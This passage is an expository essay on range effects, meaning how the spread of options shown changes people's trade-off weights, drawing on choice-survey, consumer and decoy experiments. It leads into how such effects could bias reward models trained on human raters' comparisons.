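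Yeung and Soman made price hard to judge by giving only the monthly payments, surcharges and free gifts, and easy to judge by adding a single effective price. They also varied how easy quality was to judge by showing some students only the screen size and memory, and others an overall rating as well. The table shows the average preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the cheaper computer) to 9 (definitely the more expensive one).

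| Easy to judge | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Neither | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Price only | 6.27 | 4.53 |
| Quality only | 4.73 | 6.27 |

The ranges mattered only when one attribute was easier to judge than the other. When price was easier to judge, the difference in quality seemed smaller to students who saw the wide ranges, while the difference in price seemed about the same. They therefore favoured the cheaper computer more. When quality was easier to judge, the difference in price seemed smaller to them, so they favoured the more expensive computer more.

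A preference can stay stable even if the range affects both attributes, because the exchange rate stays the same when both differences seem smaller by the same proportion. But when both attributes were easy to judge, neither difference seemed smaller with the wide ranges, which is good evidence that people had their own standards. When both were hard to judge, Yeung and Soman expected both differences to seem smaller, and could not explain why they barely changed. Each condition had only about 15 students, so the results for any one row are rather uncertain.

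Yeung and Soman repeated the experiment, this time having people choose between the two computers, and got the same pattern. This is further evidence that the effect is not only due to how people use a rating scale. It also shows that a range effect can still occur when people are asked about only two options but can see others.

Unfamiliar numbers cannot explain all the disagreement, because Mellers and Cooke's participants presumably knew what rent and distance meant. A much larger recent experiment, reported in *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025), came closer to Beattie and Baron's result. In it, 1,603 people ranked four contracts for paid work. The experiment found no range effect when the contracts differed only in the wage and the amount of one task. When two more kinds of task were added, widening an attribute's range increased its weight, the opposite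 of what happened with the apartments.

### More levels within the same range

Market researchers often infer weights through conjoint analysis. They ask people to evaluate whole products, then use a statistical model to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the evaluations. In *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance*, Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink (2002) compared this method with four other measures of importance: regression coefficients, the spread in how attractive people found an attribute's levels, graded paired comparisons (where people say how strongly they prefer one thing to another) and people's own ratings of importance.

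Changing the range affected all five measures. In conjoint analysis, this is not necessarily a mistake, because an attribute's importance is usually a normalised weight, which should grow with the range. For example, if an attribute has a weight of 1/3 and its range triples, its weight should rise to 0.6. The exchange rate has changed only if the weight rises by more or less than that.

De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments*, note that several conjoint studies found greater weights for attributes with more levels. The number of levels should not affect the weight. If a study uses prices of $10 and $40, adding $20 and $30 in between leaves the swing from worst to best unchanged, so the weight of that swing should stay the same.

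Verlegh and colleagues found this number-of-levels effect in two of their five measures. In the conjoint estimates, inserting two intermediate levels changed the importance of an attribute about as much as tripling its range did. They think this is most likely because people tend to spread their impressions and answers evenly over the available scale, so extra levels push the two ends further apart.

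Noguchi and Stewart describe a similar effect of spacing in ratings of apartments. With the shortest and longest commutes held constant, people found an 18-minute commute less attractive when many of the other commutes took 10 to 13 minutes than when many took 23 to 26. People can therefore judge the same option differently in two sets that have the same ranges.

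## How much do price ranges move the results of choice surveys?

Economists use surveys to put a price on things that aren't sold, such as cleaner rivers or fewer power cuts. Respondents choose between described options at prices the researcher sets. If those prices affect the results, a government could approve or reject a project because of the survey's design.

### How a discrete choice experiment works

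In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several attributes. For example, Carlsson and Martinsson (2006), in *How much is too much?*, asked Swedish households to choose between pairs of electricity contracts. Each contract had a connection fee and specified how many power cuts of 4, 8 or 24 hours the household would have over the next five years.

The researcher then fits a logit model, which gives each attribute a weight and predicts that people will usually choose the option with the higher weighted total. Willingness to pay for an attribute is its weight divided by the weight on price. In the Swedish survey, a 24-hour power cut on a winter weekend had a weight of −1.376, and each 100 kronor of the fee had a weight of −1.667. Avoiding the power cut was therefore worth 1.376/1.667 of 100 kronor, or about 83 kronor.

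This method is the established one most similar to how AI developers fit reward models, and in both, a trade-off is a ratio of two weights. The main difference is that a survey designer sets the level of every attribute, whereas AI raters compare finished responses that nobody has broken down into attributes.

### What happens when the prices change

To test whether prices affect the results, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and show each group different prices for otherwise identical options. People who see higher prices should turn down more of the paid options, but their willingness to pay should be the same as everyone else's. Researchers compare willingness to pay, which is a ratio of weights, rather than the weights themselves, because a group that answers less consistently gets smaller weights on everything but the same ratios.

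Carlsson and Martinsson gave a second group the same kinds of choices with 200 kronor added to every fee. The differences between the fees stayed the same, but the estimated value of avoiding a 24-hour power cut on a winter weekend rose from 83 to 126 kronor.

*Price vector effects in choice experiments* (Hanley, Adamowicz and Wright, 2005) found no significant effect from changing the prices in a survey about water quality. *Choke price bias in choice experiments* (Mørkbak, Christensen and Gyrd-Hansen) found that the highest price affected how people valued the qualities of minced pork.

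*Revisiting cost vector effects in discrete choice experiments* (Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2019) reviews these studies and others by Ryan and Wordsworth (2000), Kragt (2013) and Su and colleagues (2017). The table shows the lowest and highest prices in each study.

| Study | What people valued | Lower prices | Higher prices | Willingness to pay with the higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
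| Ryan and Wordsworth | Cervical screening | £2–35 | £7–60 | Different for most attributes, but not for whole packages |
| Hanley and colleagues | Water quality | £0.67–8 | £2–24 | Higher, but not significantly |
| Carlsson and Martinsson | Fewer power cuts | 125–375 kronor | 325–575 kronor | Higher for 11 of 12 kinds of power cut, significantly for 9 |
| Mørkbak and colleagues | Minced pork | 20–80 kroner | 20–120 kroner | Significantly higher for every attribute, by up to 68% |
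| Kragt | River catchment | A$30–400 | A$50–600 | Significantly higher for only one attribute |
| Su and colleagues | Rice | $0.40–0.60 | $0.80–1.20 | Significantly higher |

These results are mixed, although willingness to pay tends to be higher when the prices shown are higher. The study by Su and colleagues is notable because people were making real purchases. Ryan and Wordsworth changed the levels of three attributes at once, so their results may not be due to price alone. In a seventh study, Svenningsen and Jacobsen (2018) multiplied the prices by ten but also changed whether people paid with real money, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

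The null result for water quality does not show that the prices had no effect, because the survey was too imprecise to distinguish a substantial effect from chance. Glenk and colleagues report a 45% difference between the two groups' estimates, which was large enough to change whether a project would pass a cost-benefit test. They describe it in one place as a 45% fall with the lower prices and in another as a 45% rise with the higher ones. These descriptions conflict, since a 45% fall with the lower prices is an 82% rise with the higher ones, but the difference is substantial under either.

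Researchers have little guidance on which prices to use. Glenk and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that people should choose an option with the highest price in no more than 5% to 10% of the choices where it appears. Otherwise, researchers make an educated guess about what people might pay, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

### Restoring Scottish peatland

Glenk and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 1,726 people in Scotland. Each person made eight choices between two programmes for restoring damaged peatland and doing nothing extra, at no cost. The programmes differed in how much peatland they would restore to good condition, which areas they would focus on, and how much extra tax each household would pay every year for 15 years.

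There were three sets of prices:

- **Low:** £10, £15, £30, £45, £90 and £150
- **Middle:** £10, £25, £50, £75, £150 and £250
- **High:** £10, £40, £80, £120, £240 and £400

Every set started at £10, so the step from paying nothing to paying the lowest price was always the same.

When a £150 programme was offered, people chose it 19% of the time in the low set and 30% of the time in the middle set. Glenk and colleagues take this as evidence that people judged prices relative to the others in their set, but someone with fixed preferences could show the same pattern. £150 was the highest price in the low set, while in the middle set the other programme sometimes cost £250, which would make £150 a better deal. People also chose £10 programmes more often as the other prices rose, from 47% of the time in the low set to 55% in the high set.

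Willingness to pay is a better test, because the logit model accounts for what else was on offer. Glenk and colleagues calculated it for a policy that would restore half of the peatland in poor condition and half of that in intermediate condition, focusing on wild areas and places with a lot of peat. The amounts in the table follow from their estimates for the separate attributes.

| | Low prices | Middle prices | High prices |
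|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly willingness to pay, all respondents | £47 | £62 | £69 |
| Share who always chose the cheaper programme | 16% | 22% | 27% |
| Yearly willingness to pay without those people | £103 | £156 | £217 |

With everyone included, the high prices raised willingness to pay by 45%. But the estimates for individual attributes were imprecise, and only one of the 12 comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

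The gap between the low-price and high-price groups grew from 45% to 111% when Glenk and colleagues excluded people who, whenever they chose a programme, picked the cheaper one regardless of what it would achieve. Ten of the 12 comparisons also became significant at the 10% level. Cheaper programmes tended to offer smaller improvements, so these people's choices made it look as if they disliked restoration, which lowered the average. This shortcut was most common with the high prices, so it lowered that group's average the most and hid part of the difference between groups.

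The 111% figure probably overstates the effect, though. Always choosing the cheaper programme may reflect a real preference rather than a shortcut. Someone who values restoration a little might pay £15 more for a better programme, but not £100 more. Large price differences are more common in the high-price set, so more people with modest but consistent preferences would choose the cheaper programme every time. Excluding these people removes more low values from the high-price group than from the low-price group, which widens the gap even if the prices did not change anyone's preferences.

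The 45% figure avoids this problem because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, but it depends on a statistical assumption about how sensitivity to price varies between people. Glenk and colleagues also report estimates based on a different assumption, which imply a gap of about 80% for the same policy with nobody excluded.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay 100 zloty a year for ten years to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 1,000. Together they would pay 1 million zloty to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is 1 million zloty.

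Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, tested whether this figure depends on the prices in a survey. They asked 1,299 people in Poland to make 12 choices between two drugs and no drug. The drugs differed only in their yearly cost and in how many deaths from cardiovascular disease they would prevent per 1,000 people over ten years (one, two or four). Yearly costs ran from 50 to 300 zloty for one group, 100 to 600 for another and 200 to 1,200 for a third.

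The table shows the average value of a statistical life in millions of zloty. The first row is based on what people would pay to prevent two deaths instead of one, and the second on what they would pay to prevent four instead of one.

| Additional deaths prevented per 1,000 people | 50–300 zloty | 100–600 zloty | 200–1,200 zloty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

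The estimates differed most between the middle and high prices in the first row, by about 25%. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, but the difference between the high-price and low-price groups was significant in a second model that accounted for respondents' characteristics. The estimates did not rise steadily with the prices, since the middle prices gave the lowest value in the first row.

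This experiment rules out a very large effect. The highest prices were four times the lowest, so the value of a statistical life should have quadrupled if people had judged each price only by its position in the range, but it rose by 12%. A moderate effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the high-price group in the first row runs from 0.67 to 1.72 million zloty.

The effect may have been small partly because the choices were relatively simple. The drugs differed in only two ways, as did the work contracts for which Bondi and colleagues found no range effect. The peatland programmes had five attributes and the electricity contracts had seven. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of attributes in a price experiment of this kind, and the surveys also differed in many other ways.

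### Anchoring, ranks or relative thinking?

Higher prices could raise willingness to pay for at least three reasons, which would have different consequences for anyone trying to prevent the effect.

Price ranges may affect answers through anchoring, in which people who are unsure of a value start from a number they have just seen. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked people whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more. Carlsson and Martinsson suggest another explanation, that people in choice surveys take high prices as a sign that they ought to pay more.

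People may also respond to a price's rank (cheapest, second cheapest and so on) rather than its amount. A researcher can test this by replacing each price with its rank in its set. If only ranks matter, the same weight per step should fit every group, even though a step is worth more money in some groups than in others. Kragt found that people accepted each price level about equally often in both versions of the Australian survey, which fits this explanation. In the peatland survey, however, the share choosing the highest price fell from 19% to 14% as that price rose from £150 to £400. The drop is small for such a large increase, but it suggests that the amounts had some influence.

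The third possibility is relative thinking, in which a fixed difference in price matters less to people when the range of prices is wider. People would then pay an extra £50 for a better programme more readily when prices span a range of £390 than when they span £140.

Most of the experiments cannot separate these explanations, because multiplying all the prices raises the anchors, stretches the steps between ranks and widens the range. The Swedish survey is more useful because adding 200 kronor to every fee changed neither the ranks nor the range:

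| Change to the survey | Anchoring predicts | Ranks predict | Relative thinking predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to every price | Higher willingness to pay | No change | No change | Higher |
| Multiply every price by the same number | Higher | Higher | Higher | Mixed, usually higher |
| Begin with an unusually cheap improvement | Lower | No change | Little change | No significant change |

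The first row supports anchoring, but it also fits the magnitude effect, since the same difference is a smaller share of a higher fee. The size of the increase is about what the magnitude effect would predict. Total willingness to pay to avoid one of each of the 12 kinds of power cut rose by 84%, from 393 to 725 kronor, while the average fee rose by 83%. The close match may be a coincidence, since the individual estimates varied widely. An income effect would have lowered willingness to pay, because higher fees leave people with less money to spend.

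The last row counts against the simplest form of anchoring, in which the first price people see influences all their later answers. Carlsson and Martinsson started one version of their survey with a choice in which avoiding two 24-hour power cuts cost only 75 kronor more, and found no significant effect. Zawadzki and colleagues also found none when the first choice included the highest or lowest price, or when people saw a list of all the prices beforehand. But *Starting Point Anchoring Effects in Choice Experiments*, by Ladenburg and Olsen, found that changing the prices in a practice question could shift later choices. A practice question may have more influence because it appears in the instructions, where people might take its prices as typical.

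After the choices, Zawadzki and colleagues asked everyone for the most they would pay to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 1,000. If the prices had changed what people thought the drug was worth, these answers should have differed between the groups too. They averaged 356 zloty in the low-price group, 361 in the middle group and 416 in the high-price group, and the differences were not significant. The gap between the low and high groups was 17%, compared with 12% in the estimates from the choices. The answers therefore do not clearly show that naming an amount avoids the problem, although Zawadzki and colleagues conclude that they varied much less than the estimates.

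There is some separate evidence that people judge costs in proportion to prices. In *Search Costs and Context Effects* (2024), Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues had people search online for lower prices and changed the scale of the prices without changing the effort each search took. The estimated cost of searching rose with the price scale. Anchoring on the product's value would not readily explain this, because it gives people no reason to value their effort more. But larger prices usually come with a wider range, so the result does not show whether people compared each saving with the range or with the price itself.

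The minced pork survey could help show whether people use ranks or relative thinking, because Mørkbak and colleagues raised only the highest of six prices, from 80 to 120 kroner. The prices of 20 and 38 kroner were still two steps apart, so people who used ranks would treat the difference between them as before. Under relative thinking, that difference should matter less once the range extends to 120 kroner. Comparing only the choices between the five lower prices would therefore distinguish the two explanations, but a single weight on price averages over all the choices, including those with the highest price.

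Willingness to pay can also appear to rise when nobody's preferences have changed. *Conjoint analysis. The cost variable* (Slothuus Skjoldborg and Gyrd-Hansen, 2003) used 1,991 Danish interviews about hospitals and health care, and found that a wider range with higher payments lowered the weight on price and raised willingness to pay. But when the analysis allowed for the possibility that people dislike having to pay, whatever the amount, the coefficients on some other attributes lost significance and others changed sign. A model that leaves out this fixed dislike spreads it over the price range, so each krone seems to matter more when the range is narrow than when it is wide.

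A fixed dislike of paying any fee cannot explain the Swedish result, because both electricity contracts always had a fee and the dislike would cancel out. But the result could still arise if people mind each extra krona less when the fee is already high.

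## Why does a wider range sometimes lower a weight and sometimes raise it?

In Mellers and Cooke's study, apartment hunters cared less about each minute of commuting when commutes varied more. But in a study by Bondi and colleagues, people who ranked work contracts with four attributes gave an attribute more weight when it varied more. Economists have a theory for each result, and the theories differ in one assumption.

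### Range-frequency theory

Both theories owe something to an older idea about perception. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge how large something is partly by its position in the range and partly by its rank. *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, a set of notes on the subject, gives a formula equivalent to

J = aR + (1 − a)F

R is the value's position in the range, (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), and F is its position in the ranking, (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of values. In experiments, a is about 0.5, so range and rank matter about equally.

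Suppose someone sees commutes of 10, 11, 12, 18 and 26 minutes. The 18-minute commute is halfway along the range (R = 0.5) and fourth of five (F = 0.75), so its judged length is the average, 0.625. If the commutes are 10, 18, 23, 25 and 26 minutes, the 18-minute commute is still halfway along the range but only second of five (F = 0.25), so its judged length is 0.375. This fits the finding that people like an 18-minute commute less when most of the others are shorter.

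The range part of the formula makes any fixed difference look smaller when the range widens. But the theory covers only how large a difference looks, not whether people pay attention to the attribute at all.

### One formula with two opposite assumptions

Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, suppose that people choose the option with the highest value of

V = w(Δ₁)u₁ + w(Δ₂)u₂ + … + w(Δₙ)uₙ

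u₁ is what the option's level on the first attribute is really worth to the person, and Δ₁ is the range of those values among the options. The function w(Δ) is a multiplier that raises or lowers the per-unit weight, not a normalised weight. It stays constant for someone with a constant exchange rate.

In relative thinking, w(Δ) falls as the range widens, so a fixed difference counts for less. The formula comes from Kőszegi and Szeidl's *A model of focusing in economic choice* (2013), which instead assumes that w(Δ) rises with the range because people focus on the attributes where their options differ most. For example, someone choosing between Los Angeles and Chicago may think mostly about Los Angeles's much better weather, even if Chicago is slightly better in many other ways that together matter more.

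A simple version of the multiplier is w(Δ) = Δ^γ, where γ is between −1 and 0 for relative thinkers, above 0 for focusers, and 0 for people with constant exchange rates. The table applies this formula to a person whose choices imply a price of $250 for a vacation day when vacations vary by 20 days. It shows the price their choices would imply if vacations varied by only 10 days and the range of salaries stayed the same.

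| γ | Type of person | Implied price of a vacation day |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Judges only by position in the range | $500 |
| −0.5 | Relative thinker | $354 |
| 0 | Constant exchange rate | $250 |
| 0.5 | Focuser | $177 |

Both theories also require w(Δ) × Δ to increase with Δ. This product is how much the whole swing from worst to best counts in the person's choices, so it corresponds to the normalised weight before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. A wider range must therefore raise the normalised weight, which rules out the first row of the table, where the range sensitivity index is 0. Relative thinkers have an index between 0 and 1, and focusers have one above 1.

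Bushong and colleagues explain the condition with the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges and can have only one. The range on each fruit's attribute is the difference in value between getting that fruit and not getting it. The apple's range is wider because the person values the apple more, so a relative thinker shrinks its value by a larger factor. Without the condition, that could make the person pick the orange.

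The same reasoning applies to any choice between two options that differ on two attributes, such as a better product at a higher price. If the gain in quality is worth Δq and the extra cost is Δp, the person picks the better product when Δq^(1+γ) is greater than Δp^(1+γ). Dean (2022) shows in *Choice Set Effects* that this gives the same answer as comparing Δq with Δp directly, so γ has no effect on the choice. An experiment with two attributes can therefore reveal either kind of range effect only if people see, or at least think of, other options.

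With three or more attributes, the theories can disagree even when there are only two options. Suppose the first option is better by 2 on one attribute and by 3 on another, while the second is better by 5 on a third. The options are equally good, but a relative thinker prefers the first because its advantages are spread over attributes with narrower ranges, which get more weight. A focuser prefers the second because its single large advantage attracts more attention.

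### Evidence for relative thinking

Bushong and colleagues tested their theory by asking 570 people to rank four contracts for tedious work. Each task was to count how often a symbol appeared in a grid, which took about 55 seconds. Two of the contracts were the same for everyone, and the other two stretched the range of either effort or pay:

| Contract | Wide range of effort | Wide range of pay |
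|---|---|---|
| Clearly the best | $2.80 for 2 tasks | $4.50 for 14 tasks |
| Less work | $2.20 for 14 tasks | $2.20 for 14 tasks |
| More pay | $2.80 for 18 tasks | $2.80 for 18 tasks |
| Clearly the worst | $2.20 for 30 tasks | $0.50 for 18 tasks |

Average effort and average pay were the same in both groups, so the result could not come from people comparing each contract with the average. To give everyone a reason to rank honestly, the experimenters drew two contracts at random and gave each person the one they had ranked higher.

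If people are relative thinkers, four extra tasks should seem like less work when effort varies widely, so more people should prefer the contract with more pay. In the group with the wide range of effort, 46.3% preferred it, compared with 35.5% in the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009).

Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested both theories with products that people might really have to buy. Each of 150 participants made 18 choices between buying a high-quality version of a product, buying a low-quality version and buying nothing. In one choice, the two versions were ten cinema passes and five. The participants separately stated how much each version was worth to them.

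Someone who values the two versions at $46 and $26 has no reason to buy the better one at $66, so its price should not affect how much they would pay for the other. But it does widen the range of prices. Since buying nothing costs $0 and provides no quality, prices span $66 while quality spans only $46. A relative thinker therefore gives a dollar of price less weight than a dollar of quality, and will pay more than $26 for the cheaper version. With a γ of −0.31, the most they will pay is 26 × (66/46)^0.31, or about $29.10.

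People behaved much like this. When Somerville raised the price of an option that hardly anyone would buy, more people bought the other one. On average, the seemingly irrelevant option made people willing to pay about 17% more.

Somerville's *Supplement to "Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice"* (2022) gives a main estimate of −0.34 for γ. In the vacation example, that would mean a price of $316 over the shorter range and a range sensitivity index of 0.73. That index is between the lowest and highest values that Fischer found for trade-off judgments. When Somerville estimated γ for each person, about 75% of the estimates were negative.

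People might also have inferred from high prices that a product was better than they had thought. Somerville checked this using the second time people saw the same product, when anything they had learned from the earlier prices should still have influenced them. Allowing for this learning weakened the estimate only from −0.31 to −0.24. But this experiment cannot separate the effect of the price range from the effect of the prices' magnitude, because people could always buy nothing for $0, so the range always equaled the highest price.

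### Evidence for focusing

Bushong and colleagues suspected that focusing might dominate when options have many attributes, because people can't attend to all of them. Bondi and colleagues tested this by adapting the contract experiment. In their simple version, the two fixed contracts paid £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and £2.70 for 12. The remaining contracts widened either the range of effort, to between 1 and 20 tasks, or the range of pay, to between £0.10 and £4.80.

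In the complex version, every contract also required people to translate numbers into letters and wait a few minutes, clicking a button whenever it appeared. The levels of these extra tasks were the same whether effort or pay had the wide range. Each of the four groups had about 400 people.

Bondi and colleagues then ran the simple version again with 802 new people, who could earn an extra £0.50 by finishing their ranking within 30 seconds. Without the bonus, the median time had been 35 seconds.

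The table shows how many people preferred the fixed contract with less work. A positive difference means that effort mattered more when its range was wide, as focusing predicts, and a negative one means that it mattered less, as relative thinking predicts. The differences use unrounded percentages.

| Experiment | Wide range of effort | Wide range of pay | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
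| Bushong and colleagues, two attributes | 53.7% | 64.5% | −10.8 |
| Bondi and colleagues, two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Bondi and colleagues, four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
| Bondi and colleagues, two attributes with time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

With four attributes, the focusing effect was large and statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it was clearly larger than with two (p = 0.01). Time pressure also produced a significant focusing effect, but the evidence that it differed from the effect without time pressure was weaker (p = 0.08). That evidence was much stronger among people who ranked the obviously best contract first and the obviously worst one last.

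The two manipulations may have worked in the same way. People took an average of 49.6 seconds to rank the complex contracts, only about five seconds longer than the simple ones. Those with four attributes to consider therefore spent roughly half as long on each one, so in a sense they were also short of time.

Other experiments with many attributes support focusing. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström found that people chose an option more often when extra options widened the range of its strongest attribute. According to Bondi and colleagues, the attributes in that study were payments on different dates. The effect shrank when people saw the payments as numbers instead of graphs, or had to wait before answering.

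In *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues (2019) studied work spread over many days in exchange for a bonus paid all at once. Bondi and colleagues report that people were willing to work 22.4% more than ordinary discounting of future rewards could explain. Each day's work was a small disadvantage, easy to overlook next to one large payment.

### Why the first result did not replicate

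The simple version of the contract experiment closely followed the original, but the relative thinking effect disappeared. The sample was large enough that a relative thinking effect of more than about 6 points is unlikely. The range could still have affected individuals. Each person saw only one set of contracts, so the experiment could only compare group averages, and the opposite effects on relative thinkers and focusers would have cancelled out if the two types were equally common.

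The null result also fits poorly with Somerville's estimate of −0.34 for γ. One group saw a range of pay about 9 times as wide as the other group did, while the other group saw a range of effort about 6 times as wide. If that estimate held and values rose in a straight line, people would have wanted about four times as much money for an extra task when pay varied widely. That should have changed many choices, unless people's tastes differed enormously. The same calculation predicts an almost equally large change in the original experiment, where the effect was only 11 points. So even if relative thinking occurs in both settings, its strength in shopping decisions is a poor guide to its strength in work decisions.

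Bondi and colleagues consider two main reasons why their study did not replicate the original result. Their tasks were easier and fewer, so effort may have mattered too little for its range to have much influence. They also recruited from Prolific instead of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The original participants ranked their contracts in a median of 19 seconds, which suggests they were more rushed or less careful.

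But if haste caused the original result, time pressure should have brought back relative thinking, and it produced focusing instead. Bondi and colleagues say they can only speculate, and that the original sample may have contained more relative thinkers.

### Can both theories be right?

Relative thinking and focusing can both operate in the same person if they affect different steps. Someone might first choose which attributes to attend to, favouring those with wide ranges, and then judge differences on those attributes relative to their ranges. Bondi and colleagues write the weight as w(Δ) = f(Δ) × r(Δ), where the attention multiplier f rises with the range and the relative thinking multiplier r falls. A wider range therefore raises the weight if f changes faster and lowers it if r does.

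Bushong and colleagues had already sketched a version with specific numbers, in which a wider range can raise or lower an attribute's weight for the same person. If three attributes have ranges of 3, 2 and 1, they receive 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the person's attention. If the second range grows from 2 to 3, it ties for widest and its share rises to 3/8, an increase of 50%. With Somerville's γ, relative thinking would lower its multiplier by only 13%, so the attribute would gain weight overall. But if the widest range grows from 3 to 4, the order and the attention shares stay the same, so only relative thinking has an effect and the attribute loses about 9% of its weight.

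This sketch gives two attributes equal attention regardless of their ranges, so it cannot explain the focusing effect under time pressure. Bondi and colleagues let both multipliers depend on the number of attributes and on mental load, which fits all their results. But a model this flexible could have fitted the opposite results just as well. It is useful for predicting new situations only if, under the same conditions, a wider range reliably moves the weight in the same direction.

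Results so far do not match what focusing predicts. The peatland programmes in Glenk and colleagues' survey had five attributes, so focusing should have made respondents more sensitive to price when prices varied widely, which would have lowered their willingness to pay. Their willingness to pay rose instead. The higher prices may have raised it through anchoring or magnitude, hiding any focusing effect.

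Quick decisions do not always lead to focusing either. Bushong and colleagues describe experiments by Walasek and Stewart in which people rapidly accepted or rejected many gambles with an equal chance of winning one amount or losing another. In one condition with a narrow range of losses, people weighted a dollar of loss 2.28 times as heavily as a dollar of gain. In another with a narrow range of gains, the figure was 0.81. This is relative thinking, since each dollar counted for more on the side with the narrower range.

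### Do ranges explain decoy effects?

Much of the evidence for relative thinking comes from decoys, options that few people choose but that change the choice between the others. Bushong and colleagues give an example with three jobs:

| Job | Salary | Days off |
|---|---|---|
| X | $100,000 | 199 |
| Y | $110,000 | 189 |
| Z (the decoy) | $120,000 | 119 |

Someone who values a day off at $1,000 finds X and Y equally good and Z much worse. Adding Z doubles the range of salaries but multiplies the range of days off by eight. A relative thinker then cares less about days off and picks Y, while a focuser cares more about them and picks X. In experiments, decoys usually help the option they most resemble, which here is Y.

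But a decoy can also help a similar option by giving people an easy argument for it, if the decoy is worse in every respect than that option but not than the other. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, separated this from the effect of the range by having 207 people choose between gambles for real money, such as a 70% chance of £8 and a 50% chance of £14.

Ordinary decoys made people choose the gamble they resembled more often, by about 7 percentage points on average when the same people faced both decoys. If relative thinking caused this, decoys that widened the range further should have had a larger effect, but they did not clearly do so.

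Castillo also used decoys that were no better than either gamble in any respect, such as a 30% chance of £8. This decoy doubles the range of probabilities, so relative thinkers should care less about probability and choose the £14 gamble more often. Instead, across the choices with decoys of this kind, the share choosing the gamble with the larger prize fell by 4.5 percentage points. This is a focusing effect, even though the gambles had only two attributes and nobody was under time pressure. However, it was significant only at the 10% level, and decoys that doubled the range of prizes had no comparable effect.

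Individual choices also counted against relative thinking. Castillo classified 100 of the 207 people as consistent or nearly so. Another 68 responded to a decoy only when it was worse than just one of the gambles, and only 3 followed the pattern that relative thinking predicts. These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because a gamble's value depends on its probability multiplied by its prize, while the theory adds up separate attributes.

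Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, tested the theory's reliance on the range more directly by adding a second decoy inside the range of the existing options. This left every range unchanged, so under the theory it should not have affected the choice between the main options, but it did.

Daviet and Webb found that another model, pairwise normalisation, explained people's choices better than the range did. In this model, which Landry and Webb develop in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), people compare each option with every other option separately. If one option has level a of an attribute and the other has level b, the first scores a/(a + b) on that attribute. Any new option adds comparisons, so it can change the result even if its levels fall within the existing range.

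In its simplest form, this model also produces magnitude effects. The difference in scores between 10 and 20 vacation days is 10/30, or 0.33, but between 110 and 120 days it is 10/230, or 0.04. Some apparent range effects could therefore come from these pairwise comparisons. Range-frequency theory could also explain the second decoy's effect, since an extra option inside the range changes the ranks of the others.

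### Which options set the range?

To predict a range effect, a researcher also has to know which options people have in mind. In Somerville's experiment, these were mostly the options currently on offer. The range of prices in the previous choice had only about 7% of the influence, and earlier choices had even less. But the instructions told people to treat each decision as the only one that day, and consecutive choices were usually about different products.

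The range people expected beforehand can also matter. Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine buying a $500 phone after half an hour in a shop, then asked whether they would fill out a 15-minute survey to save $5. One group imagined having expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes there, and 58% said yes. The other group imagined having expected to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend between 15 and 45 minutes, and 44% said yes. Both groups faced the same decision, so the difference came from the prices and times they had expected.

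Walasek and Stewart's experiments suggest that people can also learn a range over a session. Participants saw each gamble alone, so they could learn the range of gains and losses only from the gambles they had already seen. Someone who rates AI responses for hours is more like these participants than like Somerville's, who made varied shopping choices.

AI responses can differ in accuracy, length, tone and many other ways, and raters often judge them quickly. The contract experiments suggest that such conditions favour focusing, but the peatland survey and the rapid gambles point towards relative thinking. An analyst who guesses the wrong direction could make the error worse. In the vacation example, a focuser with a γ of 0.5 appears to value a day at $177 instead of the true price of $250. Correcting for relative thinking of the same strength would lower the estimate further, to $125.

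## How would a range effect enter a reward model?

Developers infer a reward model's trade-off weights from raters' choices, but they cannot separate what the raters want from how they reacted to the options they saw. If raters care less about each minute of delay because the delays they saw varied widely, the reward model will also give each minute less weight.

### From comparisons to a reward

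The developer starts with a query set, the collection of pairs that raters will compare. For a chatbot, a pair is usually two responses to the same prompt. For a robot, it is two trajectories, records of what the robot did over some period. A rater picks the better option in each pair.

The developer then assumes that every option has a hidden score, r, and that raters usually pick the option with the higher score. The standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

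P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, raters pick each option half the time. If A leads by 1 point, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, 88%. This is the logit formula that economists use in choice surveys. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

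The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

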